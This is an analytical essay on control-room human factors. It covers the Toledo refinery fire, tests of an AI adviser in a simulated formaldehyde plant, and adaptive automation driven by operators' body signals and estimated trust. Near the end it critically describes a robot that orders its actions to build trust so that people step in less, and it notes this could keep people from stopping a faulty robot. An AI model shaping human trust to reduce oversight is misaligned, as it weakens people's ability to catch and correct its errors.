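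The radio recordings are the strongest evidence, because the speakers did not know what would happen. "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this," one said. The interviews are less reliable, because people who have lost two colleagues may remember the hours before as more frightening than they seemed at the time, or may have reasons to slant their accounts of their own part. But the operator's memory of being overwhelmed fits the alarm records, and there is no good reason to doubt it.

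The delay is harder to explain. The drum's alarm sounded at 6:10, and the operator called the field workers at 6:16. The console received 55 alarms in roughly that time, which probably slowed the response. But draining vessels was routine at this refinery, so the operator might also have waited because a little liquid in the drum did not seem urgent.

The two interview remarks suggest different problems. An overwhelmed operator needs fewer alarms or more help, while one who regards the situation as normal and thinks "we can get this" needs a clear limit beyond which the unit must stop. The same crew could have both problems, since people who are too busy to assess a situation may go on assuming that it is manageable.

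The Board also quotes general guidance that sudden danger can startle people into a "fight or flight" response and inappropriate action. In a U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) statement on the report, its chairperson, Steve Owens, spoke of the need to manage "highly stressful abnormal situations". Both passages describe the kind of situation the operators were in, but neither is evidence of what any of them felt. An analyst using SPAR-H would have to decide from this record whether the operators' stress was high or extreme, and the choice would change the estimated error rate by a factor of 2.5.

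### Why nobody stopped the crude tower

Stopping the crude tower in the afternoon would almost certainly have prevented the fire, because every later step depended on the naphtha the tower was producing. The refinery could also have put the tower into hot circulation, stopping the feed and circulating the oil already inside at a lower temperature. Managers and engineers discussed both options between 3 and 4 p.m. and decided against them. By then the tower had exceeded its relief setting eight times.

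One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it. Notes from the meeting included an instruction to lower the furnace temperature, which would have reduced the pressure. The night shift's handover notes left out this instruction, and an operator understood his next job was to restart the tower's cooling flows. The night coordinator told the Board that he had never seen the plant run in this state and had no technical guidance for it.

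Refinery rules gave qualified operators the authority to shut down a unit when conditions were unsafe, and some had used their right to stop work before. The Board concludes that using this authority that day was "absolutely necessary", but also calls it a last resort that companies should not depend on. Using it requires one person to contradict the group during a confusing event, when stopping has an obvious downside and continuing may still turn out well. The coordinator did order a shutdown at 6:27, but too late. By then he knew that liquid had reached the furnaces, and he called the choice "a very easy decision".

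The refinery's new owner, Ohio Refining Company, has since written a procedure that requires shutdown or circulation when pressure in the tower is excessive. According to the Board, it would have required one or the other before noon on the day of the accident. An operator who is tired, overloaded or too optimistic can still compare a pressure reading with a written limit. Operators following such a limit will sometimes stop a tower that would have recovered, but after repeated overpressure it is reasonable to accept the lost production and the dangers of restarting the unit.

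### Does "operator error" hide the real causes?

Some safety researchers object that studying operators' trust and stress distracts from the people who designed and managed the plant, and the Toledo accident is strong evidence for their view. In 2016, during the design of the gas plant, a review team deleted a planned safeguard that would have closed the naphtha valve automatically when the absorber tower was too full. During an upset in 2019, an operator opened the same valve for the same reason as in the later accident, and naphtha overflowed into the fuel gas drum. The mismatch between the two level gauges was also the same. The refinery investigated and took action on a different piece of equipment, which had become blocked. A 2020 hazard review of the gas plant did not consider the overflow because the fuel gas drum was part of another unit's review.

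The refinery relied instead on alarms and the operators' response to them. Naphtha overflowed from the absorber tower 16 minutes after the tower's high-level alarm, and reached a furnace ten minutes after the alarm on the fuel gas drum. Both intervals are shorter than the 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow cite as the minimum for counting an alarm as a safety layer. The operators also had no procedure for finding and stopping the source of liquid in the drum. US workplace safety inspectors cited BP for failing to fix slow-loading screens on one of the control room's consoles.

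The Board nevertheless says that operators caused the accident by opening valves and removing a flange, and lists the missing safeguards and management failures as contributing factors. This emphasis on the last human actions is hard to reconcile with a passage the Board quotes from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who observes that accident reports often blame operators for behaving inadequately when the earlier risk assessment had assumed they would behave correctly.

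*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed eight investigations of the accident and found that most blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, inadequate training and inadequate procedures. The nuclear regulator had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reports the Kemeny Commission's conclusion that the main problems were with people and not with equipment. The commission's findings also name institutional and mechanical failures, so it disagreed with other investigations less than the headlines suggested.

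Despite this objection, the operators' decisions still mattered. At Toledo, a written procedure required the naphtha valve to stay closed while the gas plant was in bypass, and another said never to drain material to the ground. People broke both rules, and why they did so matters. But their state mattered so much because the design relied heavily on them. An automatic cut-off would have closed the valve regardless of how the operators felt or whether they remembered the procedure.

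Hindsight makes the operators' decisions look worse than they were. A reader of the report knows which of the 3,712 alarms mattered, that the tower's outlet was closed, and that the bypass line led to the fuel gas drum, but the operators who opened the valve at 5:41 knew that one drum was almost full and another was mostly empty. Judged fairly, on what they could see, their choice was a mistake that many competent people would have made.

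Hindsight also makes other outcomes look easier to achieve than they were. The Board writes that with fewer alarms, operators might have traced the naphtha and closed the valve in time. The 2019 overflow gives this some support, because operators stopped the flow before naphtha reached the furnaces. But the Board does not give the alarm rate for the 2019 overflow, so the comparison can't show that the alarm flood kept operators from stopping the naphtha in time in 2022.

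### What has changed since

The Board made seven recommendations, four to Ohio Refining Company and three to industry bodies. It made none to BP, which no longer operates the refinery. The Board asked Ohio Refining to install engineered protection against overfilling, widen its policy on abnormal situations, strengthen employees' authority to stop unsafe work, and reduce alarm floods. It asked the American Petroleum Institute for guidance on preventing overflows, and the International Society of Automation for alarm targets that apply to a single flood instead of a monthly average.

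The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed the recommendation on alarms on 19 December 2024. According to its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company now analyses alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The recommendation on overfilling was still open on that date. In the crude unit and the gas plant, the company had installed safeguards that do not rely solely on people, but the refinery's other vessels still needed attention, according to the Board's separate *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2024) for that recommendation.

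## The formaldehyde plant experiments: operators advised by AI

Software that diagnoses a fault and recommends a remedy might help operators during an alarm flood like the one at Toledo. A European research team built such software for a simulated formaldehyde plant and tested it mainly on engineering students. Participants who received its advice reacted much sooner to two of the three faults. The evidence that it made their work easier is weak, and the team did not test how participants would respond to wrong advice.

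### The plant and the participants

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde by reacting methanol with air. It has six sections and 80 alarms, plus nuisance alarms that participants should ignore. Participants work at three screens: an overview of the plant, a detailed view of one section, and a support display with the alarm list. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the full experiment in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. Each participant dealt with three faults.

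| Scenario | What fails | What the participant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic control of the pressure in the methanol tank | Set the nitrogen flow by hand |
| 2 | The tank's main nitrogen supply | Switch to the backup, and slow the pump while it starts |
| 3 | Temperature control in the heat recovery section | Call the supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating until a field worker makes the repair |

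In the first two scenarios, the danger is low pressure in the tank. A pump draws methanol out, and nitrogen normally flows in to replace it. Without enough nitrogen, the tank can collapse inwards, or air can leak in and form a flammable mixture. The third scenario sets off a flood of alarms. All participants faced the scenarios in the same order, so they were more practised and more tired by the time they reached the hardest one.

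The team compared four set-ups, each of which added one kind of help.

| Set-up | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

The 92 volunteers had an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, and a few were doctoral candidates or professors. They watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training, then did three runs of 15 to 18 minutes each.

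The last two set-ups differ only in whether the AI advises the operator, so comparing them shows its effect. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, report 47 participants in this comparison, but their two groups, 23 without AI and 25 with it, add up to 48. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, report the same two groups and a total of 48, so the 47 is probably an error. The smaller samples behind some results matter more than this discrepancy. Mietkiewicz and colleagues had performance data from 21 people in each group, and smartwatch data from only 14 without AI and 17 with it.

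### How the adviser works

The adviser has two parts. A probabilistic network, called a dynamic influence diagram, detects the fault and chooses a remedy. If the remedy involves setting a valve or a temperature, a reinforcement-learning agent proposes the exact value, having learned by trial and error which settings bring the plant back to normal.

To detect a fault, the software looks for observations that do not belong together. It calculates

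conflict = log [P(a) × P(b) ÷ P(a and b)]

where a and b are two observations, such as "the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode" and "the nitrogen flow is low". The result is above zero when the two occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the valve is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 5.1% of the time, nearly always because someone has set it low by hand. Unrelated observations would coincide 0.9 × 0.051 = 4.6% of the time. If these two in fact coincide only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 46, its logarithm is positive, and the software registers a conflict. It then adds a possible fault to the calculation. Suppose that the automatic control is broken 0.1% of the time, and that all three conditions coincide 0.09% of the time. The ratio becomes

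(0.9 × 0.051 × 0.001) ÷ 0.0009 = 0.05

and its logarithm is negative. A broken control explains the readings, so the software reports that fault.

Next, the software forecasts the plant's condition for the following ten minutes, one minute at a time, under each action the operator could take. For each action, it multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its cost and adds up the results, then recommends the action with the lowest total. The team put the cost of a tank explosion at about US$1 million, so an action that left a 2% chance of one would have an expected cost of $20,000.

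In the first scenario, the diagram recommends switching the valve to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The agent narrows this to 5.6. In training, the agent lost points in proportion to how far the plant's readings were from their setpoints. Nobody can easily inspect how it arrives at a number, so the adviser shows the agent's value only if it falls within the diagram's range. Otherwise the participant sees only the range.

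This is a sensible safeguard against an implausible number from the agent, but it does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the range would then be wrong too. In the second scenario, the adviser first diagnoses a failed control valve, then switches to a failed nitrogen supply when the conflict persists ten seconds later. It can correct itself because its designers included both faults. They built the diagram around the three scenarios, and they made a smaller model just for the third because modelling the whole process was not feasible. The experiment therefore tested the adviser only on faults its designers had prepared it for.

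### Faster reactions to the easier faults

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured how long participants took to perform the first control action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual, and how long they took to make the main correction.

| Average time in seconds | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: first action | 276 | 107 |
| Scenario 1: main correction | 339 | 259 (not significant) |
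| Scenario 2: first action | 267 | 63 |
| Scenario 2: main correction | 361 | 155 |
| Scenario 3: first action | 190 | 117 (not significant) |
| Scenario 3: main correction | 788 | 680 (not significant) |

The gains in the second scenario are large, and three minutes can determine whether a tank is saved. But part of the difference comes from earlier warning, because the adviser can give the cause of a fault before any alarm sounds, while participants without it usually had to wait for the alarm. Earlier warning benefits a plant, but it does not show that participants decided faster once they knew about the problem. A simple early alarm might have produced some of the same gain.

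Participants did not benefit equally from the AI. With AI, the standard deviation of the time to the first action exceeded the mean in the first two scenarios, which suggests that many participants acted almost at once and a few took several minutes. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) offer some reasons in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*. Several participants did not notice the suggestion at first, and many chose to follow the on-screen procedures instead. Some skipped crucial steps while using the adviser and failed to solve the problem. Others tried to follow the advice and the procedures together, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the advice.

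The papers report conflicting results for overall performance. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the journal article, reports a lower overall score with AI in its results section but better overall performance with AI in its discussion. The lower score is almost certainly a mistake, because the score is based on how quickly participants recovered the plant, and the same paper reports that the AI group recovered it faster. In the journal version, the AI group has the higher score. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also found better performance with AI in the first two scenarios, and no difference in the third.

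The score is a poor measure of intervention quality. The fastest quarter of recoveries count as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and the rest as "poor", so about half will be poor however well everyone does. Even a safe recovery counts as poor if it is slow. The adviser made participants faster but did not clearly make the plant safer. Abbas and colleagues found that the runs' outcomes, which ranged from a safe plant to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

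The adviser helped least in the third scenario, an alarm flood, which most resembles the conditions at Toledo. The recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, and participants had to copy each new value by hand while also attending to alarms. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI group followed the advice less precisely and rated its workload higher in this scenario. The supervisor had told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but no participant in any set-up dealt with only that alarm.

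Abbas and colleagues suggest letting the software make such rapid adjustments itself once the operator has agreed. That would remove the delay from copying numbers, and an operator who only copies numbers provides little check on the software. But it would increase the level of automation, and the operator would be agreeing to a series of future settings without seeing them.

### Did the adviser reduce workload?

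Abbas and colleagues report a lower workload with AI, but the statistical tests in Mietkiewicz and colleagues give this little support. After each scenario, participants rated the task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own effort, performance and frustration. The total did not differ significantly between the groups, and only frustration was significantly lower with AI (p = 0.04 on one test and 0.02 on another). A cautious threshold for six comparisons would be 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008, so even the difference in frustration could easily be chance.

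The smartwatch data are also unconvincing as evidence that the AI adviser made people calmer. The AI group had a lower average heart rate, but the difference was borderline on one test (p = 0.05) and not significant on the other (p = 0.09). The researchers compared raw heart rates without adjusting for each person's normal rate. Skin conductance was, if anything, higher in the AI group, though it would be expected to be lower in calmer people.

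Amazu and colleagues asked all four groups how well the alarm colours and the procedures had supported them. In the first scenario, participants without coloured alarms gave alarm prioritisation an average of 2.8, while the other groups gave it between 4.3 and 4.4. Ratings of the procedures hardly differed between the group with AI and the group that had the same procedures without it. Colouring alarms by priority is much cheaper than adding an AI adviser, but these ratings don't measure whether the colours helped participants intervene better.

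### Did participants understand the plant less well?

Mietkiewicz et al. and Abbas et al. both report lower situation awareness when AI advised operators. However, Abbas et al. contradict their own results by writing in their conclusion that awareness increased. The evidence comes from a questionnaire after each scenario and three spoken questions during it.

On the questionnaire, Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the ten ratings. Abbas and colleagues report a lower combined score for the AI group, but there is a problem with their formula. Amazu and colleagues calculate the score as

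understanding − (demand − supply)

where demand is how complex and changeable the situation seemed, and supply is how much attention the participant had to give it. Abbas and colleagues print only "demand − supply". If they calculated it that way, a participant overwhelmed by the situation would get a high score, and the AI group's lower score would be good news.

The two groups' scores on the spoken questions, which researchers marked from 1 to 5, differed clearly. But the groups answered different first and second questions. For the first, participants without AI had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, while those with AI had to answer "What is the AI decision support system about?" A person can know exactly which alarm matters and still describe the software poorly. The researchers also questioned the AI group earlier, sometimes in the second minute instead of around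 the sixth, so these participants had had less time to watch the plant. The researchers could see which set-up each participant was using, which may have influenced the scores they gave.

The third question is better evidence because its wording was the same for everyone. After participants had intervened, the researchers asked them what they expected to change in the plant, and why. The AI group again scored significantly lower. Participants who work through a full procedure have to diagnose the problem before they act, while those with the AI adviser get the diagnosis and a short list of steps. The AI group plausibly learned less about the plant as a result, but the scoring leaves some doubt about how much less.

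Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that operators should use the adviser when they are short of time and the ordinary procedures otherwise. Amazu and colleagues go further and recommend delaying the adviser's suggestions so that operators rely on their own judgement first. This might protect their understanding, but it would lose some of the head start that made participants faster. A compromise would be to warn operators of the fault at once and show the recommended steps only when they ask.

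### Trust, pulse and skin conductance

Abbas and colleagues found that participants who trusted the adviser more reacted faster and had a lower pulse and skin conductance. They interpret this as a sign that people who trust the system are more relaxed. The data do not show that calm, trusting operators make better decisions.

The links with pulse and skin conductance may not be real. Abbas and colleagues compared dozens of measures and looked for correlations stronger than 0.4. Even 30 measures give 435 pairs, so some strong correlations will appear by chance. If the smartwatch data came from the same 17 people that Mietkiewicz and colleagues used, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to pass the usual 5% test, even if it were the only one tested. When Abbas and colleagues applied a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons, they still reported that slower reactions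 went with lower trust, but they no longer mentioned pulse or skin conductance. They also describe the test they used for this as one that compares the averages of two groups, which is not a test of correlation.

Another problem is that participants rated their trust only once, after all three scenarios, when they already knew how well they had done. Solving the problems quickly could have made them both calmer and more trusting of the adviser. One participant who mostly ignored the advice and failed gave it a higher trust rating than another who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person believed, in hindsight, that the advice would have worked, in which case the rating cannot explain what the person did earlier.

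Even a reliable link between trust and fast reactions would not show that participants used good judgement, because the adviser's recommendations were correct and anyone who followed them without thinking would react quickly and correctly. A low pulse might mean that a participant understood the situation and had it under control, or had stopped worrying about whether the advice was right. The smartwatch readings would look the same in both cases, and in this experiment the result would be the same too.

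### Advice that counts as correct by definition

Abbas and colleagues treated the agent's recommendations as optimal and measured how far each participant departed from them, which they call an error. They argue that this is justified because larger errors went with worse outcomes and slower recovery. But an overwhelmed participant would both depart from the advice and lose control of the plant, so the correlation does not prove that the advice was the best possible. In one close comparison of two participants, the one who followed the agent's values better recovered more slowly and had worse consequences.

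The assumption is reasonable for judging whether people can carry out good advice, but it means the experiment can't be used to judge whether they can resist bad advice, because a participant who rejected a recommendation for a good reason would score worse. Most students in one of the Berlin experiments followed a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the formaldehyde results suggests that the formaldehyde participants would have done better.

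In an invented example, Alice follows every recommendation, while Bob checks each one and so rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. In this example, anyone who rejects wrong advice then does the right thing.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Alice acts correctly | Bob acts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 2% | 98% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% |

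Alice looks like the better operator in an experiment where the advice is always right, but Bob does better once more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. If following wrong advice can destroy a reactor while rejecting good advice only reduces production, Bob may be the better choice at a much lower error rate. An experiment with no wrong advice cannot show which participants are like Alice and which are like Bob.

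### Predicting failure from plant logs

Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict which participants would fail, using only records that a control room already keeps: the plant's readings, its alarms, and the participant's actions on the screen, such as opening a procedure or switching a valve to manual. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats a system as moving between hidden states and estimates the current state from the data each one tends to produce. The model had three states and updated its estimate every second.

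One of the three states appeared only in the runs of participants who failed. The researchers report an accuracy of 95.8% for the model's predictions in the alarm flood, consistent with 46 correct out of 48. They write that the model could forecast failure well in advance but give no typical warning time, so it is unclear whether an operator would have, for example, 30 seconds or five minutes to respond.

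The accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants failed. If six of the 48 had failed, a program that always predicted success would be right 87.5% of the time. The researchers also don't describe testing the finished model on a separate group of people. They identified the "failure" state by checking which state matched the participants who had failed, so the model might do considerably worse with new people.

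It is also unclear whether the model's predictions reflect anything about the operator. The researchers classed runs as failures partly based on whether the reactor overheated or the plant shut down, and the model's data include the plant's own readings. A model could therefore predict overheating from a rising reactor temperature, without any information about the operator. Such a forecast of the plant's state could still be a useful warning. To find out whether data on the operator's actions improve the predictions, the researchers could compare the full model with one that uses only the plant's readings. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet connected the predicted failures with workload or situation awareness.

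Logs have practical advantages over body sensors. They cover every operator, and nobody has to wear anything. Amazu and colleagues found that participants did not mind the smartwatch or the eye-tracking glasses, but concluded that eye trackers are acceptable only in tests and simulators. Heart data need a lot of processing before they are informative, and staff have to set up the watches correctly to avoid losing data. Amazu and colleagues therefore suggested looking for signs of workload and situation awareness in operators' recorded actions. However, an operator who is thinking hard and one who is not paying attention may look the same in the logs, because both may leave no record for several minutes.

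### Advisers for working plants

Suppliers now offer AI advisers for real control rooms, such as Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant. A supplier can count how many problems its software predicted and how many minutes' warning it gave, but these figures measure the software's performance, not the operators'. To judge the effect on operators' errors, a plant would also need to know how often operators follow wrong advice, how often they reject good advice, and how well they manage when the adviser is unavailable.

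These figures are easier to collect in a simulator, where experimenters can insert a wrong recommendation among correct ones, as the Berlin team did. They can insert only a few, because operators who keep seeing bad advice will become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test needs many operators. If 25 operators each received one wrong recommendation and five followed it, the estimated rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 41%.

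## Automation that adjusts to the operator's estimated state

The formaldehyde team predicted which participants would fail but did not act on the predictions. Adaptive automation acts on such estimates while the operator is working. It may take over a task when the operator seems overloaded, hand one back when attention seems to be drifting, or explain more when the operator seems too trusting. Researchers have built such systems in simulators, and some have reduced errors. But it is often hard to tell whether errors fell because the system adjusted to the operator's state or because operators got more automation or information.

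Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, describe three possible triggers for changing the automation: events that designers expect to be demanding, the operator's performance, and signals from the operator's body. The first two don't require the operator to wear sensors, but an event that overwhelms one operator may be routine for another, and performance may not drop until the operator is already in trouble. If Hockey is right that people under strain protect their main task, body signals could give an earlier warning. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) gives this some support, since people's task performance and the bodily signs of their workload did not change together.

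### How the Sheffield system works

By 2010, Hockey was working with control engineers at the University of Sheffield on an adaptive version of the cabin air simulator, which Ting, Nassef and colleagues describe in *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state*. The team left out the faults and varied how many of the five air variables the operator had to control by hand.

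The system takes two measurements from the operator's body. The first is heart-rate variability. The heart constantly speeds up and slows down a little, and one of these rhythms repeats about every ten seconds. It usually weakens when people make a mental effort. The second comes from electrodes on the scalp:

brain index = theta power at the front of the head ÷ alpha power further back

Theta waves repeat 4 to 7.5 times a second, and alpha waves 8 to 12.5 times. As a task gets harder, theta tends to strengthen and alpha to weaken, so the index should rise.

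In preliminary sessions, participants kept the air within its normal limits more than 95% of the time on average, but only 90% when they controlled all five variables. The brain index rose with the number of variables they controlled (p = 0.047). Heart rhythm showed no significant relationship with that number, so the team's own data gave little support for the heart measurement.

The system applies fuzzy rules to the two measurements to predict how much of the time the air will stay in range. For example, the predicted time in range is low if the heart rhythm is weak and the brain index is very big, and high if the rhythm is medium and the index is small. In fuzzy logic, a measurement can count partly as "medium" and partly as "big", in which case the system blends the results of the rules for both. A psychologist helped write the rules from theory, and the engineers weighted them differently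 for each participant because people's bodies react differently.

A second set of rules combines this prediction with how much of the time the plant's air variables have been drifting between their normal range and the error range, to predict the level of error.

| Predicted time in range | Little drift | Some drift | A lot of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low error | Medium error | High error |
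| Medium | Low error | Low error | High error |
| High | Low error | Low error | High error |

The body signals change the prediction only in the middle column. The system predicts an error when the plant is drifting a lot and no error when it is hardly drifting, however relaxed or strained the operator seems. The categories overlap, so the boundaries are less sharp in practice, but this version still relies heavily on the measured process state.

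If the system predicts an error, or an error has already occurred, it hands one more part of the process to the automation. Otherwise, it hands one part back to the operator. After an error, it waits 150 seconds before changing the level of automation again.

The pause is necessary because each change affects the measurement that caused it. When the automation takes over a variable, the operator has less to do and the brain index should fall. The system may then hand the variable back, which makes the index rise again. Without a pause, control could switch back and forth every few seconds, and operators would have trouble keeping track of which variables they were controlling.

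The system also averages the body signals over the last 128 seconds and updates the average every second. This smooths out brief disturbances but delays the response. If an operator's index suddenly doubles from 1 to 2 and the system reacts when the average reaches 1.5, the reaction takes 64 seconds, because half of the window must fill with new readings. If the system reacts at 1.75, it takes 96 seconds. In the distillation column example, the operator had five minutes between the alarm and the danger point, so a 64-second delay would use up about a fifth of that time. If the operator then needed help with three variables and the system paused after each step, help with the third would come five minutes after help with the first.

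### Fewer errors, but more automation

Nine participants, all researchers or doctoral students with more than ten hours' training, each did three 40-minute runs. The system used body signals and drift as well as actual errors in the first and third runs, but only actual errors in the second. Some weeks later, the team repeated the experiment but left drift out of the prediction. Judging by its averages, this second session appears to have had only six or seven participants.

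| | First run: body signals used | Second run: errors alone | Third run: body signals used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1: average error | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.064 |
| Session 1: average level of automation | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Session 2: average error | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.056 |
| Session 2: average level of automation | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

In all four comparisons, average error was lower in the runs that used body signals. Ting and colleagues also report that participants did better on secondary tasks and felt less strain. But the level of automation was more than twice as high in those runs. The simulator's automatic controllers were reliable and the experiment included no faults, so giving them more of the work would probably reduce errors regardless of when it happened.

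To test whether the timing mattered, the team would have needed a run with the same amount of automation at times unrelated to the participant's state. A system that reacts only to errors is a weak comparison because it acts after something has already gone wrong. A system that reacted only to drift would have been a better comparison, because drift also predicts errors and can be measured without electrodes.

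The individual results are less consistent than the averages. Ting and colleagues write that the adaptive system reduced error for all operators, but in the first session three of the nine had more error in the first run than in the second, and five had more in the third run than in the second. One participant's error more than doubled, from 0.065 to 0.156, when the system used body signals, although the automation was doing more of the work. Average error also rose from 0.048 to 0.064 between two runs with the same system, a rise almost two-thirds as large as the difference between the first and second runs.

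Ting and colleagues conclude that the system worked best when it combined body signals with drift. Their averages do not support this, because error was slightly lower in the second session, when drift was missing. The sessions are hard to compare, though, because participants had more practice by the second one and some had dropped out. Even in that session, the system still reacted to actual errors, which caused more of the changes than body signals did. Neither version shows how well a plant would run if its automation responded only to the operator's body signals.

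### Three reasons for a low brain index

Ting and colleagues warn that a low brain index can mean the operator has little to do, is not making an effort, or is tired. These states call for different responses.

| Why the index is low | What the operator can do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Little to do | Has capacity to spare | Leave things as they are, or hand back a task |
| Not making an effort | Could do more but isn't engaged | Give the operator an active task |
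| Fatigue | Can do less than usual | Take over more work and find someone to relieve the operator |

The Sheffield rules treat a small index as a good sign, so the system would hand work back to an exhausted operator unless the heart signal or the plant's readings indicated trouble. It would detect the mistake only once the air began to drift, and by then the operator would have more to do than before.

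Other information can narrow down the possible causes of a low index. The system has a count of the variables under manual control, so if the operator is controlling five, the cause can't be that there is little to do. It could still be fatigue or lack of effort, which call for opposite changes in automation. Asking the operator, or checking how long ago they last slept, might help distinguish the two.

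Aricò and colleagues tested 12 trainee air traffic controllers with a system that helped when their brain signals indicated high workload, for example by hiding irrelevant aircraft and showing only critical alarms. The help came on mostly during the demanding part of the task and reduced workload. It stayed off when workload was low because the researchers did not want to leave the trainees with too little to do.

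*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) addressed the opposite problem, operators having too little to do. Fourteen professional controllers supervised a highly automated system that rarely required them to act. When brain signals showed that a controller's vigilance was falling, the system reduced the automation and gave the controller more manual work. Brain signals, eye tracking, performance and the controllers' own ratings all indicated that this kept them more involved.

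Both approaches can be right, since one is meant for overload and the other for boredom, but the signals for the two states overlap. Aricò and colleagues cite evidence that theta activity rises as a task gets harder, while Di Flumeri and colleagues cite evidence that it rises as vigilance falls. Alpha activity helps to separate the two, because it falls with difficulty but rises with drowsiness. A tired operator struggling with a difficult fault may show some of both patterns. If the system classified that operator as bored, it would add manual work when the operator was already struggling.

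### Trust as part of a control loop

A system can also change how much it explains instead of how much it does. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built an aid that gives people more or less information according to their estimated trust and workload. Participants carried out a simulated military search online. Before they searched each of 15 buildings, a robot reported whether gunmen were inside and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but participants who wore light armour and met gunmen lost another 20 seconds.

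The robot was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this. At the lowest of three transparency levels, it gave only its report and recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected, and the highest also added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

Akash and colleagues treat trust and workload as hidden states, each either high or low, that the system has to infer from behaviour. Agreeing with the robot indicates high trust, and responding slowly indicates high workload. The chance of moving between states depends on what the robot recommends, whether its last recommendation was right, and how much information it shows (its transparency). The team estimated these chances using data from 196 people who had worked with each level of transparency.

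After every choice, the system updates its estimate with Bayes' rule:

P(high trust, given agreement) = P(agreement, given high trust) × P(high trust) ÷ P(agreement)

In the fitted model, people with high trust agree 97.87% of the time, and people with low trust only 0.29%. Suppose the system puts the chance of high trust at 60% before a choice. If the person agrees, the estimate becomes

(0.9787 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9787 × 0.6 + 0.0029 × 0.4) = 99.8%

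If the person disagrees, it falls to about 3%. "Trust" in this model therefore depends almost entirely on whether the person has just agreed, which nearly removes Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. A participant who rejects a recommendation because the thermal images plainly contradict it will appear to have low trust, even though that person has used the aid well.

The system then chooses the level of transparency that should lead to the best combination of correct decisions and fast responses. Designers set the balance with a weight, ζ:

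total reward = ζ × decision reward + (1 − ζ) × speed reward

The team tested weights of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.95 in two further experiments, with 100 and 97 participants. Fixed high transparency produced the best decisions but the slowest responses, while fixed low transparency produced worse decisions but faster responses. All three adaptive versions fell between these two on both measures. With the version weighted at 0.91, participants made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer.

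The loop therefore lets designers trade accuracy against speed, but it did not beat the best fixed setting on either. If only correct decisions matter, designers would do better to show the thermal images every time. Akash and colleagues also did not compare the loop with one that varied transparency at random, which might have produced a similar compromise. They acknowledge that they fitted the model to people who saw one level of transparency throughout a mission, so it does not account for how people react when the display keeps changing.

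The loop would be harder to use in a plant, because one of the model's inputs is whether the last recommendation was right. Plant operators may never learn this, unlike the participants, who learned it within seconds.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

The search task shows why more trust is not always better. Gunmen were in half of the buildings, so when the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance that they were inside. For someone with no other information, the average cost of taking the advice was

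0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

while heavy armour always cost seven. When the robot recommended heavy armour, light armour would have cost 17 seconds on average. The best policy without the images was therefore to follow the robot's advice to wear heavy armour and ignore its advice to wear light armour, although both were right equally often. Well-calibrated trust has to take account of the cost of a mistake as well as the robot's accuracy.

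The loop does this to some extent. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the system tries to increase trust. When it recommends light armour and the person's trust seems high, the system shows more information so the person can spot a mistake. In most situations, the highest level of transparency was the most likely to turn high trust into low trust. This was useful because people who could see the images had good reason to reject some of the advice.

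Other systems aim mainly to raise trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot cleared a table while a person watched and could step in. It planned its actions to build trust, moving plastic bottles first and a fragile glass last. When it reached for the glass, people intervened 71% less often than they did with a robot that did not plan this way. They never intervened when it reached for a can. As a result, the human-robot team scored better.

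This is a good outcome if the robot can handle the glass. But success with bottles is weak evidence that it can, and the same strategy would discourage people from stopping a clumsy robot. In a plant, an operator could come to trust an aid after months of easy recommendations, and the aid could then give a wrong one in an emergency.

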